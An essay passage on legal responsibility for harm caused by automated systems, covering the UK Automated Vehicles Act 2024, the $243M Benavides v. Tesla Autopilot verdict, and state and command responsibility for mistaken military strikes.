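The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving cars in advance. Each car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving. She must still be sober and insured, and she must take over when the car signals her to, after enough warning. Under a 2018 law, the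 insurer pays the victims first and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since the law protects the nearest human and holds the company to account. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to make cars safer, not to assign blame. It is not yet fully in force, and the government has aimed for the second half of 2027.

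#### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

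McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled separately. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%, according to Marquette Law School. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports.

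The split reflects that a driver can be badly at fault and a company can still have contributed by selling a system that encourages drivers to trust it too much. The outcome also depends heavily on which law applies. Under the EU directive, the fault of a third party such as McGee does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victims. If the victims proved a defect, Tesla could have had to pay the whole $129 million and then pursue McGee for his share. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it would have given no basis for the $200 million.

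Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla in February 2026. Tesla says that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In September the victims' side told the appeal court that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the award on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). There is no public sign of a ruling on the appeal, so the verdict shows what one jury thought and does not yet settle the law.

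### War

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. If its forces break the law, the state must end the violation, make reparation and, where necessary, guarantee that it will not happen again. This avoids most of Sparrow's problem, because nobody has to work out what a machine or its operator intended. State responsibility is hard to enforce, however, since few courts can hear a case against a state that does not consent.

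States therefore often pay without accepting blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down, but did not admit legal liability. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for damage to the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

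Criminal law punishes individuals, and it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilian objects. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school. Just Security notes that the strike is still unlawful if that belief was negligent, so the state can break the law of war without any of its officers committing a war crime.

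Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the people under his control. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard, but that is the Rome Statute's wording for civilian superiors. For a military commander, it is enough that he should have known of the crimes. The greater obstacle to holding a commander liable is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, or if a machine made the error, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

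These rules don't deal well with an accumulation of small errors. Everyone who handled the Minab file may have been only slightly careless, and a criminal court cannot combine their states of mind to find one of them guilty. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It can arise without AI, and it describes what happened much better than Sparrow's imagined aircraft does. The UN mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to call the Minab strike a war crime, and the argument for recklessness is stronger if commanders did ignore warnings about old intelligence.

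The person who sets the pace of strikes can foresee the risk of error better than anyone who reviews a single target. If one target in 1,000 is still wrong after every check, each reviewer can reasonably believe that her target is correct. But a commander who orders 1,000 strikes has a 63% chance of hitting at least one wrong building. He should have to justify that risk because he can know it in advance, even though he doesn't intend the error.

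For individuals, Just Security argues that the American military offence of dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge than a war crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or deliberately failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only people in uniform, so it could not be used against a civilian defence secretary or a contractor, and prosecutors would still have to identify a particular person with a particular duty. An army could create that duty in peacetime by assigning every entry on its target list to a named officer, who must recheck the building by a set date.
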